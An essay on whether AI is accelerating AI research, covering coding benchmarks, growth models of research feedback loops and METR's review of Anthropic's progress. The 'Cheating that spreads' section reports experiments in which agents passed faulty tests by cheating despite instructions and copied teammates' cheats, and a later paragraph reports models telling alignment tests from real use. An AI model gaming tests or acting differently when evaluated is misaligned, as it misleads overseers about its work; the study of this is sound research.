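Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and specified what they would accept. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Lu, Pan and colleagues report 81 per cent fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

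Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more essential requirements than the previous version. Every model Cognition compared scored lower on it, but some scores dropped much more than others.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
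| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The score of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell by more than half. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company made it by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. As the last row shows, that training added 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gain carried over to harder tasks, which suggests that SWE-2 wasn't trained to suit the older test. Mostly, the older test had understated how far Kimi K3 was behind the leaders. Both versions use the same company's grading methods, however, so they can't show whether the gain extends to other kinds of work.

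### Cheating that spreads

Teams of agents often build on each other's work, so reward hacking can spread among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit the test and to report any task they could not complete, so an agent that passed had nearly always cheated.

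In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record's contents had a large effect on gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

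One sentence in the team instructions explains the 33 per cent. It told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when he removed it from the team instructions.

In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Even when a cheat is rejected, the next agent sees a program that passes the faulty test. This is a problem for code search because systems such as AlphaEvolve show the model earlier programs to draw on. If a cheat enters the database with a high score, the model may build later programs directly from it as well as imitate it. Deleting rejected cheats might help, but Vaid has not tested this.

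Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no cheat. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' code, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. But when those networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

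Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied a cheat that the system had already accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so these rates don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models are not reliably better than another's.

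In one 2026 evaluation that METR investigated, agents tried to learn how they were being scored. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* summarise a comparison of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

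### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if every score were accurate, AI could get rapidly better at AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at the wide range of work that the economy values. More efficient algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability improves the algorithms further.

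The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency is still that *E*, the total elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, exceeds one. The path through AI now runs only through narrow capability, so broad capability has no effect on *E*. Let *p* be the percentage rise in broad capability from a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Broad capability accelerates only if

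*E* + *s* > 1

where *s* is the percentage change in *p* itself for each 1 per cent rise in *A*. Cunningham and colleagues call this term a superelasticity. It appears because broad capability grows at *p* times the growth rate of *A*. If *E* and *s* are constant, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*E* − 1) and *p* is proportional to *A*^*s*, so their product is proportional to *A*^(*E* + *s* − 1).

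Suppose *E* is 1.2, *s* is −0.3 and *p* starts at one. After *A* has risen 1,000-fold, it is growing about four times as fast as at the start. But a 1 per cent gain in efficiency now adds only about 0.13 per cent to broad capability, so broad capability is growing half as fast as at the start. It has risen about 18-fold, and it will never exceed 28 times its starting level, however far *A* rises.

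A company could get this result by automating the parts of research that are easiest to score. Its agents would make training code faster and tune the settings of each new model, and the improved models would then do more of this work. The models would improve much less at negotiating contracts or managing a factory, because those skills depend on data and experience that faster training code doesn't supply.

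Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no similar speedup on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, though it had too little earlier data to rule out a change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) likewise examines a speedup on well-specified tasks.

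METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so broad capability is still improving.

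Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity for AI capabilities in general is close to zero, because capabilities have risen steadily with compute over many orders of magnitude. But they measure capabilities with an index that combines benchmark results. If benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to check, the index could keep rising steadily while gains in other work shrank.

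Narrow progress could also become broad suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That would make *s* positive, at least for a time. But they expect AI to be less effective at finding such breakthroughs than at making improvements a benchmark can measure.

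### How quickly the signal gets corrected

Misleading scores may not last, since researchers can write new tests, users notice when a model fails, and customers can stop paying. These all correct the error, but some take much longer than others.

New tests can arrive within months. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 less than five months after the first version. But the first version had 150 tasks at more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours of skilled work, and longer tasks cost more. If METR wanted 50 tasks at the current 27-hour horizon, with two people attempting each, the attempts would take 2,700 hours and cost about $400,000 at $150 an hour. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an equally challenging set will take about ten times as much work a year later.

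AI can reduce some of the work of building and checking tests. OpenAI notes that flaws in tests are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. METR's staff found that designing a good test is harder to automate, so the people who write tests could become a bottleneck for a feedback loop that needs new tests more and more often.

Users notice a crash at once, but may take months to discover that a program is hard to maintain. AI's performance in ordinary use can also differ greatly from its performance on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At METR's doubling time, a 33-fold gap puts performance inside OpenAI about 18 months behind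 the benchmark estimate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, but his evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, and employees may choose different tasks for AI as it improves.

Paying customers are the hardest to fool, but they are also the slowest to respond. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Sales figures also can't identify which change to a model helped. A loop that tests one change an hour makes more than 2,000 decisions in a quarter, and the quarter's revenue reflects only their combined effect. Even poor revenue may not slow the loop, because AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money.

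An AI company can discover that a benchmark has misled it sooner in AI research than in other fields, because it uses the results of that research itself. If a method scores well on small models but fails in the next large training run, the company finds out within months and can drop it. It has no such direct test of whether its models are getting better at running a hospital or a factory, so it could keep improving its research agents for several generations before learning from disappointing sales that its customers had benefited little.

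## How the loops strengthen or limit one another

An AI company runs several loops at once, and each uses what the others produce. Better chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better training methods, and the resulting models help design chips. Loops that would each fade on their own can therefore accelerate together. But if progress needs something from every loop, the slowest can hold back the rest.

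### Two fading loops that accelerate together

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI software raises the flow of further software improvements by 0.8 per cent, and hardware has the same effect on itself. On its own, each loop would slow down, because 0.8 is below one. Now suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either one also raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.3 per cent. These four effects form a feedback matrix.

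| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of software improvements | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Flow of hardware improvements | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If software and hardware both improve by 1 per cent, the flow of improvements to each rises by 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1 per cent. Since the flow rises by a larger percentage than the level, both growth rates go up.

The number 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Most mixtures of improvements change their proportions when they pass through a feedback matrix, but some keep them and only grow or shrink, by a factor called an eigenvalue. The mixture that grows by 1.1 here is equal parts software and hardware. With several loops, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above one, just as it does with a single loop if *E* is above one.

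Now cut one of the cross-links. If export controls kept the new chips away from the company, better hardware would no longer help its software, and the largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.8. Software would still help hardware, but nothing would come back. For two loops that feed themselves equally strongly, the eigenvalue is

own strength + √(one cross-link × the other)

so the second term vanishes if either link is zero. A strong link can also make up for a weak one. If hardware helped software with a strength of 0.6, the link in the other direction would need a strength of only about 0.07 for growth to accelerate.

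Suppose hardware and software both start at a pace that would triple them every year. If each helps the other improve, their growth rates double in about four and a half years. If hardware no longer helps software, software's growth rate halves in the same time. Hardware's growth rate rises by about 8 per cent over the first 21 months, because software is still helping it, and then falls as that help weakens. Anyone who measured only hardware in the first year would see growth accelerating, even though the system as a whole was going to slow down.

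### The innovation network

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Its model has multiple research sectors, which could include software, chips and any other field. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, as in the Jones model, but research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome the diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a feedback matrix whose largest eigenvalue is above one.

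In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research, plus 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that the equations reach infinity at a finite date.

The most important condition for this result is full automation of software research. Once no software task needs a person, every gain in efficiency enlarges the whole research workforce. Any tasks that still need people can become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but this adds an assumption about how fast that happens. The simulation also assumes that past trends will remain a good guide during growth far faster than any in the data.

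In the Jones model, each improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately, but each turn of a real loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from seconds for a change to the code around a model, to months for better pre-training, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. If every turn takes some minimum time, however short, only finitely many turns fit into six years, so a true singularity is impossible.

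Even with that correction, growth could still be very fast. If capabilities grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, they would never reach infinity, but they would be about 310 times higher after a year. The singularity in the simulation is best read as a sign that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model slowed it.

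### The economic loop

More capable models also bring in revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data to make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could in principle sustain itself without better algorithms, because the extra chips alone would raise capabilities.

It can also push a fading software loop over the threshold. Take the earlier example in which *E* was 0.5 + (2 × 0.2), or 0.9, with 0.5 for the direct path and 2 × 0.2 for the path through AI capabilities. Now let 1 per cent more capability also raise revenue by 0.1 per cent, and let purchases of chips rise in proportion to revenue. Suppose that 1 per cent more training compute raises capabilities by 2 per cent, just as efficiency does, and that 1 per cent more compute for experiments and research inference raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 per cent. Leaving data aside, the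 condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive has three terms:

- the software loop contributes (2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8
- revenue spent on training compute contributes 0.1 × 2, or 0.2
- revenue spent on research compute contributes (2 × 0.1 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.12

The total is 1.12, so growth accelerates, although the software loop would have faded without the money. These numbers are only illustrative. There is little direct evidence on how much a given gain in capability adds to revenue or economic output.

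The loop has run quickly so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. But most of the companies' spending is funded by investors who expect future revenue. This lets the companies spend more than their sales would support, but the loop could stop suddenly if investors changed their minds, even while the models were still improving.

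A company with cash can rent existing chips almost at once. Otherwise, each turn of the economic loop waits many months for new chips, or several years for new factories and power supplies once suppliers run out of spare capacity. Outbidding rivals can shorten the wait for one company, but not for the industry as a whole. Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

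### When both parts have to keep up

In all these examples, a strong loop makes up for a weak one. That is reasonable if the loops are different ways to make progress. It fails if progress needs several things at once, because adding more of one without more of the others helps less and less.

The Jones model measures research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI labour then depends on capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work AI does on the tasks it can do with a given amount of compute.

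For example, suppose a company has 100 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The AI workforce is the number of researchers whose work the company's chips can replace on tasks AI can do. The formula in Tadepalli gives these results.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce | Total research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 900 | 360 |
| 50% | unlimited | 400 |
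| 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even an unlimited AI workforce raises capacity from 360 to just 400, because people still have to do the other half. If the share of tasks AI can do rises from 90 to 99 per cent but the AI workforce stays at 900, capacity doesn't rise, because the company has only spread the same amount of labour over more tasks. Capacity reaches 10,000 only when AI can do more of the tasks and the AI workforce also grows.

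With people and chips fixed, acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if two quantities both more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. One is the AI workforce that the same chips can supply. The other is the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do, which was 400 in the example.

Tadepalli estimates both from past growth rates. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

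Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the capability estimate takes a less direct route:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 per cent of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more compute.
3. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

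Together these imply that better software alone cuts the human-only share by about 69 per cent a year. The resulting capability returns are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

The third step is the weakest, because METR chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent a researcher's working week. But even with the lowest plausible value for this step and everything else unchanged, Tadepalli's capability returns would be about 1.4, which is above one. A harder problem would arise if AI could never do some tasks. If people always had to do 5 per cent of the work, the research capacity of the 100 researchers in the example could never exceed 40,000. That would rule out endless acceleration but allow a very large burst.

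Both central estimates are above the threshold, but efficiency only just. A 7 per cent reduction in its growth rate would put it below. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37% |
| Only capability falls short | 7% |
| Both fall short | 7% |

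The 49 per cent is the share of simulations that accelerate given the chosen ranges, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of simulations.

The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli combines four estimates, and dividing each by the growth in research staff shows how much they differ.

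| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute needed for a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Pre-training gains that do not depend on the size of the model | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Only the first of the four is about running models, which determines the size of an AI workforce, rather than training them. It is also the most favourable, but it is based on a few open models over a short period.

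These results are compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which puts the loop below the threshold at present, because the two analyses apply to different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already adds enough to research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends continued and AI did nearly all of the work.

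### The compute that Tadepalli leaves out

This model includes only inference compute for AI researchers and leaves out training and experimental compute. Tadepalli therefore calls it a theory of how AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a full account of the role of compute.

Adding experimental compute to the model would make acceleration harder in two ways. First, some of the past progress attributed to growing staff came from growing numbers of experiments. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84. Second, with a fixed stock of chips, a larger AI workforce would have to share the same amount of experimental compute. If labour and experimental compute mattered equally, with an elasticity of substitution of one, the efficiency returns would have to exceed two, instead of one, for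 progress to accelerate. A value of two is only just inside the 95 per cent interval.

Leaving out training compute also makes acceleration look more likely, because it ignores retraining delays and the fact that some algorithms help only in larger training runs. The lowest of the four efficiency estimates shows how small past progress might look if we counted only the gains that work at every scale. But that estimate covers training, so it doesn't show how much less compute models could need to run.

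Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed, which leaves out the economic loop. If efficiency kept rising 2.5-fold a year and a company's inference chips grew 3.3-fold, its AI workforce would grow more than eightfold a year. Revenue could therefore relieve the efficiency bottleneck, but it would also have to pay for better models before AI could do new tasks. Tadepalli's model also treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency on tasks that AI can already do.

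### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research. It measures whether the effect of a small improvement grows or shrinks as it passes through successive rounds of development:

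*R* = (gain × closure) / hardening

Gain is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets harder, like β in the Jones model. The effect grows if *R* is above one.

With no delay and the same measure of progress, this is the same threshold as *E* = 1. In the earlier example, the direct path had an elasticity of 0.5, so the hardening is also 0.5. If the potential gain is 0.8 but only half of it gets through, *R* is 0.8 and *E* is 0.9. If the company improves its code review and testing so that three quarters gets through, *R* rises to 1.2 and *E* to 1.1, which takes the loop past the threshold without any increase in the AI's capability.

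Hiring people or buying chips may not change *R*. In the simplest version of the model, more research effort speeds up progress but leaves *R* unchanged, so fast progress is not evidence that *R* is above one. Slow progress isn't evidence that *R* is below one either, because an improvement's effect can't grow quickly if there is a long delay before it helps with further research. If *R* is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the company spends. With a two-year delay, as in a typical chip project, it takes at least 7.6 years.

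Feedback can speed up progress even when *R* stays below one or exceeds it only briefly. In one of the illustrative scenarios in Burtsev, *R* never reaches one, but AI reaches a chosen high level of capability in 74 years instead of 96. In another, *R* rises slightly above one and soon falls back as progress gets harder. The time to a lower milestone drops from 24 years to 13 because the capabilities gained during that period remain.

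Unlike the two ratios in Tadepalli, the reproduction number includes the fraction of the potential gain that reaches the next model. But it combines capability and efficiency into one figure, so it can't show which of them is limiting the loop. It is also harder to estimate. Nobody has measured gain, closure and hardening separately, and Burtsev chose values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts.

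The same method works for a network of companies. Each has its own reproduction number, and the links between them represent improvements that spread through publications, shared software and people who change jobs. Muon, a training method that began in the NanoGPT speedrun, spread in this way to much larger models from other developers. The network's reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers and links, so it can be above one even when every company's own number is below one.

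Burtsev compares three such networks, including one of secretive laboratories and one of open competitors. The open network puts 20 per cent less effort into research and has longer delays, but it takes 2.8 years to get from the lower milestone to the higher one, compared with 6.1 for the secretive laboratories. This result follows from the strong links Burtsev gave the open network, so it doesn't show that openness would have this effect in practice. But the comparison illustrates how measurements inside each company could miss an acceleration, because they would leave out what the companies learn from one another.

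## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure these loops and rarely publish it. The closest look so far comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for part of 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is strong evidence that the feedback loop already matters. The evidence is much weaker on whether the loop could keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

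### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

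Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report would not necessarily settle the matter.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised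 if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

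The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed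 from current models.

### Why the pace might have risen

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would contribute 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else 0.18. Without AI's added help, Anthropic would then be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, so outsiders have to judge the alternatives with much less information than METR had.

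Lorica reports that METR is confident the acceleration does not come from training compute, the obvious alternative to AI as an explanation. Only faster growth in compute could have caused it, since steady growth was already part of the old pace. METR does think that causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

A new training method could also raise the pace. Epoch AI found that the scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. These models arrived along with more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so the causes are hard to separate. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, so most of that change falls within METR's comparison period. It can't explain much of a further rise after October 2025, but another change of the same kind could.

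A larger class of model could produce a one-time jump that looks like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 9 points at once. The index rises by 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, and then by 10 points the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that public models alone would allow this explanation, with Claude Mythos as the jump. Anthropic's later internal models, which outsiders can't test, make the explanation harder to defend, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

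The index could also rise because Anthropic tuned its models more closely to benchmarks. METR has two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. A constant amount of tuning would not affect Anthropic's own trend much, but an increase since October 2025 could, and the comparison with other companies doesn't show whether there was one.

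Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on which models are counted. The public mostly cannot verify how much of it is due to AI.

### More code, but how much more research?

If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's researchers should be getting much more done. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

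Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that the average researcher is more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not helped with anything else. If code and other work are equally important inputs, with an elasticity of substitution of one, the gain is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This doesn't depend heavily on how easily code can replace other work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time.

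| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time from coding to that other work. To produce eight times as much code in the few hours they still spend on it, AI must have made them more than 20 times faster at coding. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. Total output rises by nearly the same amount in both cases.

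The calculation's main weakness is that it treats every line of code as equally useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by 1.83, a rough middle value, which leaves about a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also helps less with the most important code, research output rises only about 1.8- to 2.1-fold. His best estimate is around 2.5-fold.

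Researchers may also be writing programs that are barely worth having. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says they would not have been made otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of planned research. A reader of Kwa's post objected similarly that in product development, faster coding lets people test more ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

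Staff can estimate their own productivity in surveys, but people are bad at judging it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

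METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more valuable AI made their work as well as how much faster. A researcher who builds an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week has nominally saved a lot of time, but the chart may add little to the project. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the wording.

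Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier research, reported the smallest gains. That research included an experiment in which developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

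Discoveries are closer to the purpose of research than code or opinions are. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Algorithms are the most directly connected to the feedback loop. A surge in cybersecurity discoveries, such as the more than ten thousand serious software flaws that Mythos Preview found within weeks, doesn't show that anyone is building better models faster. Public records of algorithms can miss a real speedup, because AI companies keep many of their best methods secret.

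### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what each researcher can do. Cotra gives two reasons. First, better algorithms are only one source of progress, and more training compute is another. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Second, finding better algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labour. If these matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of one, tripling the rate of discovery without more compute takes nine times the labour. In general, if AI multiplies labour by *u*, then

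overall pace = (1 + √*u*) / 2

The table applies this formula to the different estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Gain in labour | Overall pace it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Kwa's best estimate for Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4-fold | 1.5 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, November 2026 | 12-fold | 2.2 |

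By METR's central figures, AI contributes 0.72 of the old pace, which would require about six times the labour. That is well above Kwa's estimate and half of what staff now report informally. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different months and the models improved a lot in between.

Cotra thinks the gain needed today may be about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold reports. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the tenfold figure assumes that AI doubled the pace of progress, which is the claim in question, and people have exaggerated such gains before. If the real gain were a third of what staff report, the formula would give a pace of 1.5, still within METR's range.

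### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research once and then add nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to raise research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition is

*r* × *x* × 6.5 > 1

where *r* is the returns to research and *x* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models. It means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With *r* at one, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles, so those 4.5 points must double it. That works out at about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so using it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

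They then compare this threshold with experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's poll suggests, the gain would be about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over those 16 points.

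The 9 per cent figure is generous, because the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate and applies only to people's work, which is just part of research effort. But the figure is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones.

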